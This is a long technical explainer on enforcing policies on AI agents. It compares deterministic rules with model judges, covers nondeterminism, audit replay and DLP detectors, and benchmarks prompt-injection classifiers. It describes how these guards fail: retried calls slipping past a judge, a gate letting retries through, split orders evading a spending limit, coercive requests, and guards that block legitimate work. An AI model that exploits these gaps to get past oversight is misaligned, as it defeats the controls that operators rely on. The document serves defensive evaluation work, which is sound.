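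Microsoft ran the same 72 prompts through three versions of the agent. The original violated the requirement in 8% of cases, a version with a defensive prompt in 6%, and the version with the Rego rule in none. No version blocked legitimate requests. These rates probably correspond to six, four and zero prompts, so the defensive prompt's benefit is a difference of only two prompts. The Rego result is more reliable than the sample size suggests, because the rule will give the same verdict for every record with a sensitive tier. However, it still relies on the services filling in the `risk_tier` field. The code treats a record without that field as "standard", so the rule would miss records from a new service that left it out, much as the original check missed the loans service.

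The other problem was coercion, where a caller pressures the agent into acting by invoking an authority that nobody has verified. These requests were otherwise well formed, and no field distinguished them from legitimate ones. The original agent already had a keyword filter and a prompt explaining that authentication is not authorisation. Microsoft compared it on 120 new cases with a version that had a stricter prompt and another that had a classifier.

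The stricter prompt and the classifier both reduced observed violations to 0%, but the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stricter prompt and 27% with the classifier. The original agent also mishandled 27%, so the stricter prompt added 20 percentage points, while the classifier apparently stopped the coercive requests without causing more legitimate ones to be mishandled. Still, 27% is a lot of customers to turn away, and a bank would want to know why the original agent did so badly.

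Microsoft ran this test on its own product, using synthetic cases and a demonstration agent, and warns that the results are neither an industry benchmark nor an estimate of how often such failures occur in production. Its testing tool, ASSERT, generated the test conversations from a written requirement and used a language model to judge the outcomes. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports that these judges typically agreed with human annotators 80–90% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other about 90% of the time. With that much disagreement, the difference between 8% and 6% could be an artefact of the scoring, but the difference between 47% and 27% is less likely to be. ASSERT's documentation, *Concepts*, adds that results can vary between runs and that a single run is a reason to investigate further rather than proof.

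### When a rule needs a judged fact

Microsoft recommends a rule when a typed property determines the answer and a classifier when none does. The word "determines" needs some care, because there is nearly always a field that has something to do with the question. Let $X$ be all the recorded values a rule can read, and $F$ the correct answer to the question the rule depends on. The recorded facts determine the answer if there is a function $g$ such that

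$$F = g(X)$$

in every case that can occur. This fails as soon as two possible cases have the same recorded values but different correct answers. Any rule that reads only those values has to treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. A practical test is therefore to try to invent such a pair.

No such pair exists for the bank's sensitive records as long as the tiers are correct, because the requirement itself refers to the tier. A pair is easy to find for coercion, since two callers can use the same words and login method when only one has the authority they both claim.

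A pair shows only that the present fields are insufficient. If the bank kept a register of who may authorise what, it could decide some of the coercive requests by looking up a name. So before adding a classifier, it is worth checking whether someone could record the missing fact instead.

However, more recorded data does not always help. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) turns evidence about third-party tools into structured facts and applies logical rules to them. One source of evidence, a trace of the tool's calls to the operating system, can show that the tool opened a network connection, but not whether it was making an ordinary request to a web service or stealing data. Using descriptions, traces and the effects seen in mock runs, the rules classified 88% of 16 tools correctly. Adding source code analysis revealed more risky behaviour, but also led the rules to block more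 harmless tools with broad capabilities.

Another option is to narrow the question. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked at an airline agent that must not offer compensation unless the user "explicitly asks for it". A program can't decide in general what counts as asking, though it can block the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is fully enforceable, but a passenger who writes "I'd like some money back for the delay" gets nothing until they reply with that exact word.

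Such rewrites are needed less often than one might expect. Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary program logic could enforce 93 of the 126 security and safety requirements in three benchmarks, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The other 33 concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. The enforceable share ranged from 17 out of 18 for an in-car assistant to 34 out of 57 for a medical-records assistant, whose requirements a language model had written for the study. All three benchmarks cover agents with narrow jobs. In a wider review of 80 benchmarks, 68 gave either no requirements or only broad goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", which a program cannot enforce until someone specifies what they mean.

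Some requirements don't belong in a check before the action at all. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes six criteria for deciding. A requirement suits enforcement at run time if:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action takes place;
- a machine can observe the relevant facts beforehand;
- the policy can be written as a crisp rule;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgment;
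- mistakes are hard to undo;
- the outcome can be logged and attributed clearly.

Koch applies these criteria to an agent that buys supplies. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" rates high, because the vendor's identifier is either on the list or not. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" rates low, and Koch assigns it to periodic audits, human review and the design of the ranking. The criteria are a heuristic that nobody has yet tested in real deployments.

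The participants' email fits some of these criteria well and others badly. Nobody can unsend the list, so the check has to happen before sending, and the host can read the file. But deciding whether the file "contains personal data" takes interpretation. Using a classifier moves that interpretation from the rule into the score, even if the rule itself is as precise as `score < 0.5`. An operator should therefore apply Koch's criteria to the classification task as well as to the rule that uses the score. If two careful people would often disagree about a file, the classifier's score will not settle the matter, and a person should probably decide.

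### Contractors, mailing lists and split orders

Whether a rule can derive "external recipient" from the email domain alone depends on the rule's purpose. Suppose Ana, who runs the training day under contract, reads her email at ana.k@mail.example, a personal address with a public email provider. The illustrative rule from the previous section compares domains, so it treats her as an outsider. That is right if the company wants to keep its data on systems it controls, because Ana's mailbox is external whoever she is, and the domain is enough to establish that.

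If the purpose is to keep data from people who have no legitimate reason to see it, checking the domain is not enough. Ana and a stranger can both have addresses at mail.example, but only Ana should receive the data. A language model could read earlier emails and conclude that ana.k@mail.example belongs to the contractor. That would be a judged fact, and an attacker could mislead the model by signing an email with Ana's name. It would be safer to add her address to a register of contractors when she signs her contract, so that the rule can look it up. Her entry also needs an end date, or she will still count as an insider after she has left.

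An address inside the company's domain can cause the opposite problem. A mailing list such as training@company.example may have outside members, but the illustrative rule would let the spreadsheet through without further tests. This doesn't require judgment either, since the host can look up the members and derive the answer from their addresses, as long as the rule's author realises that an address can stand for many people.

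Spending limits have a similar gap. Koch's purchasing agent needs approval for anything above 5,000 euros, and the amount is in the tool call. If the agent places two orders of 3,000 euros each with the same vendor, a rule that checks each order separately allows both. A derived fact, such as the total per vendor over the past week, catches this, but it also catches two unrelated purchases in the same week. Whether two orders are really one purchase depends on what the buyer was trying to do, which the order records may not show. For most companies the weekly total is good enough, since a false alarm only leads to an extra approval.

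The recipient of the participants' list is the hardest of these cases, because two requests that say only "the venue" can refer to different places. The software could ask the employee to confirm the address instead of relying on a judge, and the click would then be a recorded fact. But the click would prove only that the employee approved the address, and people who have to confirm every email soon stop reading what they confirm.

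## What a deterministic rule guarantees when a model supplies its facts

The rule receives a "yes" and returns the same verdict whether the employee confirms the venue's address with a click or a judge infers the same thing from the request. The policy engine is deterministic either way, but an operator can conclude much less from that when the "yes" comes from a judge.

Let $R$ be the rules, $s$ the snapshot and $e$ the evidence from detectors and judges. The verdict is

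$$v = R(s, e).$$

Two checks with the same rules, snapshot and evidence give the same verdict, and the engine's determinism amounts to no more than that. The evidence is itself the output of another process,

$$e = D(c, m, h),$$

where $c$ is the content, $m$ the detector's model and prompt, and $h$ the conditions on the server that ran it. Two checks of the same spreadsheet share $c$. If $m$ or $h$ has changed in between, $e$ can change too, and then so can the verdict. The rule's determinism is conditional on the evidence.

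People who favour deterministic rules usually want something stronger, which is to know from the rules what an agent will be able to do. That argument needs four premises:

1. Every tool call goes through the check, and the host obeys the verdict.
2. The engine returns the same verdict for the same inputs.
3. The same action, on the same content and in the same circumstances, gives the engine the same inputs.
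4. The inputs are true.

The first premise is about the host, and a policy engine provides the second. With recorded facts, the third premise holds because a program that reads a domain name twice gets the same string, and the fourth holds as long as the records are right. With a judged fact, the third premise fails whenever the model answers differently on another run, and the fourth fails whenever the model is wrong. Fixing one does not fix the other. If a classifier misses the dietary column every time, the third premise holds but the list is still sent.

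Even when all four premises hold, we can use the rules to predict the verdict on a proposed call but not the agent's behaviour, because the agent still chooses which calls to propose. In Uchibeke's bounty test, the model never requested a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts under the permissive policy, so the rules did not affect those attempts.

Some guarantees hold even when the models are wrong. The inputs divide into recorded facts $x$ and judged facts $j$. The rules $R$ guarantee verdict $v$ for $x$ if $R(x, j) = v$ for every possible $j$. The illustrative email rule allows mail to a company address whatever the models output, so that verdict is guaranteed. For an outside address, the two judged facts can produce "allow", "deny" or "escalate", so no verdict is guaranteed. If the operator adds a first line that escalates any file labelled "confidential" and addressed outside the company,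 no model error can release such a file without a person seeing it. ActGov's solver could check a property like this over all values of $j$.

### No model in the decision path

One response is to exclude judged facts altogether. Uchibeke defines authorisation as a function

$$\text{authorize}(T, P, \Pi) \to (D, L),$$

where $T$ is the tool call with its context, $P$ the agent's passport (a signed list of its capabilities and limits), $\Pi$ the policy, $D$ the decision and $L$ a signed log entry. The same inputs must always give the same decision, with "no model inference in the evaluation path". Conditions can only compare values or test whether a value is in a finite set. There are no loops and no outside lookups, so evaluation always finishes.

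Uchibeke objects to a screening model in this position because it learned its decision boundary from data, and an attacker can shift the result by rewording the input. This is a better objection than the usual one about randomness because it applies even if the model gives reproducible answers, as it may well do at temperature zero.

However, the definition doesn't restrict where the context and arguments come from. In the sample refund policy, an agent fills in the reason code, so a language model probably chose it after reading the customer's complaint. The rule can verify which code the agent gave, but not whether the goods were damaged. The rule's result can therefore depend on a model's judgment even though no model runs during evaluation.

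Microsoft took the same position for its Agent Governance Toolkit. Its *ADR 0004* (2026), an architecture decision record dated 26 March, states, "Do not place an LLM in the allow-or-deny decision loop". Microsoft wanted verdicts that it could test, audit and rely on during failures, and that were fast enough to compute before every action. Speed is the weakest of these reasons, because Microsoft says guards based on language models take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and Uchibeke's service takes a median of 53 milliseconds without a model.

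Microsoft acknowledges that this approach requires nuanced reasoning about text to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft policies or review findings from trial runs. For the participants' email, the remaining options are an approved list of venues or a confirmation from the employee. These suit a company with five regular venues better than one whose agent writes to new people all day.

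### Models supply facts and rules decide

The Agent Control Specification came out of the same toolkit about two months later, with a built-in annotator type for language models. Read literally, it is compatible with the decision record, because a Rego or Cedar rule still determines the verdict. But the record's stated reason was that verdicts "cannot depend on model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability", and a rule that tests `recipient_requested.value` depends on all three. Under the specification, models still cannot choose the verdict, but they can now read open text during enforcement.

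What the remaining ban is worth depends on the rule. Consider this one:

```
# Illustration
default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.annotations.authorised.value == "yes"
}
```

The rule is deterministic, and a policy engine evaluates it outside any model. But whatever the recorded facts are, the verdict is "allow" exactly when the judge answers "yes". The real policy is therefore in the judge's prompt. Editing the prompt changes the policy but not the Rego file, so a reviewer who compares versions of that file won't see the change.

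The earlier email rule gives its judge less power, because a "yes" releases an outside email only if the classifier's score is also low. Both models would have to be wrong for the rule to release health data to an attacker's address. The judge's question is also narrower. Two people can check whether the employee's request covers this recipient by reading the request, but they would need to know the whole policy to check "authorised".

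To test whether a model's judgment alone can decide the outcome, an operator can hold the recorded facts fixed and change one judged fact at a time. If a single judged fact can turn "deny" into "allow" whatever the recorded facts are, the model that supplies it is effectively making the decision, and the operator should trust the system as much as they would trust that model acting alone.

### The model authorises and the runtime enforces

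In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) openly let a model make the decision. Their system supervises customer-service agents. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting consent. At each user message, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and works out which step each request has reached. It also names any tool the agent may now use to change an account.

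Ordinary code stores this state, discards tool names that don't exist, and removes the first unauthorised change before it runs. The verifier's prompt tells it to accept facts about eligibility only from tool results, not from what the customer says. This instruction is sensible, but only the model enforces it.

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and measured the share of tasks the agent got right every time. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, this share rose from 0.193 to 0.614 on telecom support and from 0.460 to 0.620 on airline bookings, but only from 0.596 to 0.614 on retail. In a separate airline test where simulated customers lied about their eligibility, the attack success rate fell from 20% to 8.7%.

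The airline results also include ToolGuard, which checks calls with fixed code:

| Airline tasks | Average success per run | Right all four times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.640 | 0.460 | 0.72 |
| ToolGuard (fixed code) | 0.575 | 0.520 | 0.90 |
| PolicyGuide (model) | 0.775 | 0.620 | 0.80 |

The agent with the code guard was the most consistent but the least successful. It refused forbidden changes almost as reliably as the agent with PolicyGuide, but completed only 21% of the permitted ones, compared with 59% with PolicyGuide and 43% with no guard. The ratio does not isolate the guard's effect, because it also reflects variation in the agent and the simulated customer. With 50 tasks, the difference between the two guards in the third column could be due to chance.

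PolicyGuide's enforcement is deliberately weak. After the gate blocks one unauthorised change, it stays open until the next user message so that the agent can recover. When Kang and colleagues forced immediate retries from 13 saved conversations, the gate let every retry through. A stricter gate would block those retries, but it would still enforce the verifier's judgments, which Kang and colleagues describe as probabilistic. They advise against using the system as the only control on high-stakes actions.

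### Three evaluators on the same facts

The ToolGuardian study separates the quality of the facts from how a system turns them into a verdict. Ravindran and Deochake gave three evaluators the same structured facts about 16 tools, half of them malicious. The evaluators were a logic program, a hand-written scoring program, and the language model gpt-oss-120b at temperature zero. The table gives each evaluator's accuracy, with its F1 score for rejections in brackets. F1 is high only if an evaluator rejects most malicious tools and few harmless ones.

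| Facts available | Logic program | Scoring program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 50% (0.56) | 50% (0.56) | 50% (undefined) |
| + system-call traces | 81% (0.77) | 81% (0.77) | 63% (0.40) |
| + effects in mock runs | 88% (0.86) | 88% (0.86) | 88% (0.86) |
| + source code analysis | 81% (0.82) | 69% (0.76) | 81% (0.82) |

The first row shows that a deterministic evaluator can be consistent without being useful. The malicious tools kept the descriptions of the harmless originals, so the descriptions gave no way to tell them apart. The logic program rejected five of the eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones, and would do so on every run. The language model only issued warnings. By the third row, all three evaluators have the same accuracy, which suggests that better facts mattered more here than the choice of evaluator.

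Ravindran and Deochake then tested the three evaluators on 20 requests to use a tool in a particular task, and all three got every one right. When they removed the explicit rules from the language model's prompt but left the facts in, its accuracy fell to 75%, and it wrongly blocked four of the six legitimate requests. An evaluator that denied everything would have scored 70%, because the reported error counts and F1 scores imply that 14 of the 20 requests should have been denied. Cutting rules from the scoring program also made it less accurate. The most simplified version scored 60%, although it was fully deterministic.

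The researchers write that "determinism is not the same as correctness." A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact still produces a wrong verdict. The perfect scores deserve some caution because the researchers designed the 20 requests and the rules together. The study measured accuracy but did not test whether the language model would give the same answers on a second run.

### Why a judge's answer can change at temperature zero

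A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every possible next token. Above temperature zero, the software picks a token at random, favoring those with high scores. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. A fixed random seed makes the random picks repeatable, but the scores can still differ between runs, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains for agents.

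Those differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to how servers batch requests, rather than to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its software chooses the order of additions to suit the batch size. An identical batch gives identical results, but the operator of a judge can't see or control who else is using the server, so other people's traffic can change the judge's scores slightly.

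Whether that changes a word depends on the gap between the two best candidates,

$$g = \ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)},$$

where $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are their scores. The choice flips only if the disturbance is large enough to reverse their order. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model running alone with the same model in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 steps, 62 flipped (0.19%), every one of them at a gap below 0.05. When they repeated the runs without a batch, nothing flipped.

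A judge that answers with a single "yes" or "no" should therefore be stable except on borderline cases. A judge that reasons in writing first has many more chances to diverge. In another test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 53.8% of the generated solutions to maths problems differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes. Many of those differences may be harmless changes of wording, but some could change the final answer.

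Scores have the same weakness. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports negligible variation for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. If an operator uses the probability of "yes" as a score, a threshold of 0.5 falls in the middle of the unstable range.

Operators who run their own models can make the output repeatable. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, software that fixes the order of additions for all batch sizes roughly halves the speed. Higher numerical precision removed all flips in their test but used about twice the memory and computation. They also warn against trusting a quick test. One model showed no disturbance on inputs of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens about 54% of its steps were disturbed in batches of 8 or 16. An operator who tested a judge only on 512-token prompts would wrongly conclude that it was deterministic.

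Customers of a commercial service have fewer options. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes sparse divergences in thousands of OpenAI completions with fixed seeds. It also cites differences between providers that serve the same open-weight model, so changing providers can change the evidence even if the model's name stays the same.

Rare variation in a judge's answers matters more if the agent can retry. If a judge wrongly approves a certain email in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, an agent that tries ten times will get it through with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Differences caused by batching are probably not fully independent, because only a few orders of addition are in use. The host can prevent this by storing the first answer under a hash of the judge's inputs and reusing it. Retries with the same inputs then return the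 same answer, even if it was wrong.

### Replaying a verdict and rerunning a detector

To recompute a verdict, an auditor needs the rules as they stood at the time and every input to those rules. For the Agent Control Specification, that means the manifest and policy files, the snapshot, the mode, and the outputs of the classifiers and judges. Recording the engine's version is also prudent. Microsoft's default logs omit the tool's arguments and the annotators' findings, so the host has to keep a separate record.

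That record can be small. The illustrative email rule reads only the recipient's address, the judge's answer and the classifier's score, so those three values and a hash of the rules are enough to reproduce its verdict. But the operator can't later test a new rule that reads a field nobody stored.

Uchibeke's signed log entry contains the agent, the tool, its parameters, the decision and the time. An auditor would also need the passport, the policy and the call's context from that moment. The signature shows that nobody has altered the entry since it was signed. If a parameter came from a model's reading of a document, the signature doesn't show whether the model read it correctly.

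Applying the rule again to a stored score reproduces the verdict, but running the classifier again may not. Suppose version 4.2 of the classifier gave the participants' list a score of 0.91 in November, and the rule escalated the email. In March an auditor applies the stored rule to the stored score and gets "escalate" again. The auditor then runs version 4.3 on the same file and gets 0.38, for which the rule returns "allow". "Escalate" was still the correct output for a score of 0.91. The new score doesn't show that the old one was wrong, since the update may have made the classifier worse at recognising dietary needs.

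| What the auditor does | What a different result means |
|---|---|
| Runs the old rules on the stored evidence | The log is incomplete or altered, or the engine has changed |
| Runs new rules on the stored evidence | The change to the rules affects this case |
| Runs the detector again on the stored file | The detector's output has changed, for whatever reason |
| Has a person read the stored file | The finding was wrong, or the question was unclear |

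The third row requires much more storage than the first. The operator has to keep the file, the prompt, the model version and the settings, and keeping the file means retaining personal data that the rule was supposed to protect. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old model. Even with the same version, a judge can give a different answer because the server was busier, so a mismatch here is not evidence of tampering.

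Before an update, an operator can run the old and new versions of the model several times each on a sample of stored files. If the new version disagrees with the old one more often than the old one disagrees with itself, the update has changed the evidence. Before switching, it is worth having a person label the files whose verdicts would change.

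## Evidence from data-loss-prevention services and trained classifiers

A wrong finding about the participants' list is hard to trace without knowing how the detector works. A DLP service may base a finding on a digit pattern, a checksum, a few nearby words, a table lookup or a trained model, and each fails on different files. Microsoft Purview and Google's Sensitive Data Protection, two large commercial services, document their methods in enough detail to follow how they evaluate a single number.

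### One card number, step by step

Suppose the spreadsheet has a "Notes" column where someone typed "paid by Visa 4111 1111 1111 1111". Payment companies reserve this number for testing, so it belongs to nobody. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, Purview looks for 14 to 19 digits, with or without separators, in the pattern of a known card brand. This number has 16 digits and starts with 4, as all Visa numbers do.

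Next comes the Luhn check, a calculation that card issuers build into the last digit. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. Here the 4 becomes 8, seven of the 1s become 2, and the other eight stay as they are:

$$8 + 7 \times 2 + 8 \times 1 = 30.$$

The number passes the checksum, and changing any single digit would make it fail. But one in ten random strings of digits also passes, so a long column of order numbers may well contain some that look like card numbers.

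Purview therefore looks for an expiry date or a keyword such as "visa" or "card number" within 300 characters of the number. If it finds one, the match gets high confidence, which Microsoft writes as 85. Otherwise, the match gets low confidence, written as 65. The word "Visa" in the note would give this match a confidence of 85.

In practice Purview would report nothing, because it ignores reserved test numbers by design. An operator who tested a new rule with this number could easily conclude that the rule was broken. Google Cloud's *InfoTypes and infoType detectors* similarly warns that sample data often fails too many checks to appear in the results.

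The keyword test can also assign the wrong confidence level. Microsoft's list includes "transaction" and "reference number", so an order number that happens to start like a card number and pass the Luhn check gets high confidence under the heading "Reference number". Real card numbers can get low confidence if they are too far from a keyword. In a long sheet, the heading "Card number" may be thousands of characters away from the last row, so the same column could get high confidence at the top and low confidence further down, depending on how the service extracts the text.

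*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), by Hsu and Berlin of Cisco, describes a trained detector that counts any value the text presents as a card number, even if the value fails the Luhn check or consists only of the last four digits. A mistyped card number may still deserve review, and a program can run the checksum afterward.

### Lookups, fingerprints and names

No pattern covers all names, so a company may compare a file with values it already holds. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* calls this method "exact data match". If the company loads its customer records, the service reports a cell only when it contains one of those values. Google's closest equivalent is a custom dictionary with up to tens of millions of entries. Such a lookup rarely mistakes an order number for a customer's card, but it misses every participant who isn't in the records.

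A document fingerprint recognises a form. Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* explains that the operator uploads a template and the service stores a hash of its word pattern, without keeping the document. Filled-in copies can then match in full or in part. Microsoft requires at least 256 characters of text in the template and warns that converting a file to a newer format can prevent a 100% match. If the participants gave their dietary needs on a standard registration form, a fingerprint could detect completed copies, but it would probably miss a spreadsheet that someone typed up from them.

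Google finds names partly with natural-language understanding, and Purview has ready-made detectors for names, addresses and medical terms. The medical detector is the closest match for the dietary column. However, "no gluten, please" may not count as a medical term, although it can reveal the same illness as the medical term "coeliac disease".

### What the rule receives

A finding from Google's service for one row of the list might look like this (the layout is Google's and the values are illustrative):

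```
{
  "quote": "ana.k@mail.example",
  "infoType": { "name": "EMAIL_ADDRESS" },
  "likelihood": "LIKELY",
  "location": {
    "codepointRange": { "start": "8", "end": "26" }
  },
  "createTime": "2026-11-03T09:14:07Z"
}
```

The type and the likelihood are enough for a rule that blocks, while a rule that redacts also needs the location. The quote repeats the personal data, so an operator who logs findings may want to turn it off. For larger scanning jobs, Google Cloud also reports how often each type occurred and whether the service scanned the whole resource or only a sample. If it scanned only a sample, a count of zero is weak evidence that the file contains no sensitive data.

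Purview conditions typically combine a sensitive information type with a confidence level and a count of matches. Microsoft suggests counts of five to ten for high-confidence matches and 20 or more for low-confidence ones. These counts suit the usual DLP concern, someone stealing a customer table. An agent that emails a single customer's card number to a stranger would not reach either count.

Purview's three confidence levels, 65, 75 and 85, indicate how much supporting evidence the service found, not the percentage of matches that are correct. A card number near a keyword gets 85 whether one in a hundred such matches is wrong or one in three. Google's five bands work the same way. In Google Cloud's *Match likelihood*, "very likely" means the service found many strong signals, such as a passed checksum or a relevant word nearby. "SSN 222-22-2222" is rated "very likely" to be a US Social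 Security number, while 999-99-9999 on its own is "very unlikely" because these numbers never start with 9. By default, Google's service drops matches below the middle band, "possible", before they reach a rule.

Other products use different scales, so a cut-off doesn't carry over between them. In *What do different “Confidence Levels” mean?*, Nightfall, another DLP vendor, defines its bands by probability thresholds. Presidio, an open-source detector that Microsoft developed, returns decimals between 0 and 1, but *Hardening x402* (2026) describes them as heuristic weights. A pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum. In *Create a custom sensitive information type using PowerShell*, Microsoft advises blocking on higher-confidence matches and only sending notifications on lower ones, which limits the damage from a badly chosen level.

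### Stored labels and fresh inspections

A sensitivity label records an earlier decision about a file. In Purview, that decision may come from a user, a pattern match or a trained model. A label set by the file's owner can reflect facts that no inspection would find, such as that a bland memo describes a secret merger. An automatic label may only repeat an earlier result from the same detector that would inspect the file today, in which case agreement between the two adds little. A rule can treat these labels differently only if the evidence includes who or what set the label, and when.

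Copying data can drop its label without changing what a content inspection would find. Suppose the agent pastes ten rows containing email addresses from a file labelled "confidential" into the body of an email. The label belongs to the file, so the email won't have it unless some software carries it over. Inspecting the body would still find the addresses.

When an agent summarises a file, the file's label can be more useful than inspection of the summary. If the agent writes "the two people from the Leeds office both have coeliac disease", a pattern matcher finds no email address or identification number, although the sentence may identify both people to anyone who knows the office. A host that tracks labels, as the Agent Control Specification allows, can apply "confidential" to whatever the agent writes after reading the file. However, the label then also applies to harmless sentences such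 as "we will be fourteen".

A DLP service can sometimes read the label during inspection. Google added a detector for metadata labels in March 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection release notes*. This helps when an agent attaches the original file, but a plain-text copy without metadata doesn't carry the label.

### Trained classifiers for personal data

Developers train personal-data classifiers on texts in which people or models have marked the identifiers. Hsu and Berlin gathered 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets and had GPT-5 Mini, a language model, relabel them all using one written definition for each of 12 categories. They then set each category's threshold so that at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations without that category of data triggered a false alarm. Across all 12 categories, that allows false alarms in up to 1.2% of conversations.

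The table shows how much of each category the classifier found in AI4Privacy, a multilingual set of artificial texts. Both columns use the same classifier and thresholds, and only the definition of a correct answer differs.

| Category | Found, by Cisco's labels | Found, by the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 100% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 79.7% |
| Passport number | 96.7% | 74.0% |
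| Driving licence number | 90.9% | 30.6% |
| Social Security number | 92.3% | 23.7% |

AI4Privacy's original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Cisco's definition excludes it. Two language models reviewed a sample of such disagreements, and their judgments matched Cisco's in 68% and 72% of cases. This mostly supports the stricter definition, but the classifier may really have missed something in the sizeable minority that remains. Hsu and Berlin were also testing their own product against labels made with the definitions they had trained it on, so the first column favours the product.

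Detection rates varied widely by language, even where both sets of labels agreed. For card, Social Security and tax numbers, the classifier found 100% of the English examples and 98.9% of the German ones, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's larger GLiNER model found 66% in English and 41% in Hindi. A company whose participants write in several languages should therefore test its classifier in each of them.

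Accuracy also depends on the type of document. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 99% of the email addresses in AI4Privacy. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a competing model, reports that the filter found 64–67% of all personal data in legal and medical texts, and that only 25–27% of its findings were right. The two tests cover different categories and the second requires exact boundaries, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

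An average score can conceal poor detection of the most sensitive items. In the multilingual benchmark *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found 7% of the highly sensitive items, against 74% for the language model GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found only 2% of partial identifiers. Deciding what counts as highly sensitive was itself difficult. Agreement on the sensitivity levels was 90.5%, but the reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.25. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement.

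*PIIBench* (2026) combines several datasets and reports even lower figures. Presidio had the best F1 of eight systems, at 0.14 out of 1. The scoring is strict, since a finding counts only if its type and exact boundaries are right. Still, Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers, although it has a detector for them. It may have missed them because they were made up and failed the checksum, in which case the score is weak evidence of how well it detects real ones.

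Scanned files add another source of error, because software has to turn the image into text first. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to train classifiers of document types, such as letters and invoices. They found that changing only the text-recognition software changed a classifier's accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. On documents from other sources, classifiers that use only the page image lost up to 28 points of accuracy, while those that use the text lost 3 or 4. Researchers had shared the collection since 2015, and nearly 16,000 of its pages contained sensitive personal data, including 2,342 Social Security numbers.

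### Names, dates and places as blocking conditions

The participants' email has the subject "Participants, 12 November", and most business emails end with a name. A rule that blocked every message containing a name or a date would stop nearly all business emails, even if the detector made no mistakes. Google's general date detector also matches words like "today", and its location detector matches "Paris". Cloudflare's *PII detection* warns customers that blocking on its all-in-one personal-data field will cause many false positives for most applications, because that field also covers names, dates and places.

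These categories are also harder to detect correctly. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested Presidio on two datasets. Presidio found every email address without a false alarm, but it found only between 52% and 62% of locations, and a similar share of what it marked as locations was correct. It also wrongly marked many words as names.

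A narrower detector often helps. Google suggests using its date-of-birth detector instead of its general date detector, and its street-address detector instead of its location detector. Even so, a correct match may be harmless. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), which studies tables, points out that Google's service and Presidio treat any match as sensitive without looking at the rest of the table. They would therefore treat a column of suppliers' office phone numbers the same as a column of patients' home numbers.

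For the participants' list, a better condition might require an outside recipient and a file containing both names and medical terms, because most emails contain a name but few also contain a medical term. The rule would still miss "no gluten, please" if the medical detector missed it.

### Prompt-injection classifiers on unfamiliar text

An injection classifier learns from examples of attacks and harmless text, and its score reflects how closely a new text resembles the attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 such classifiers on the kind of text an agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (simulated customer service), without running a model, so every output was harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the calls and marked each output that had changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, has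 attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers about code.

The table shows six of the classifiers. It lists false alarms at each classifier's default threshold. For the detection rates, Liu moved the threshold until only 1% of harmless texts triggered an alarm.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks found, AgentDojo | Attacks found, τ-bench | Attacks found, BIPIA |
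|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard looks like the best choice on BIPIA alone, but it detects almost none of the attacks in AgentDojo. It also gives the harmless message "Password updated" the maximum score of 1.00. The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of false alarms because each task has several outputs, and a single flagged output stops the task.

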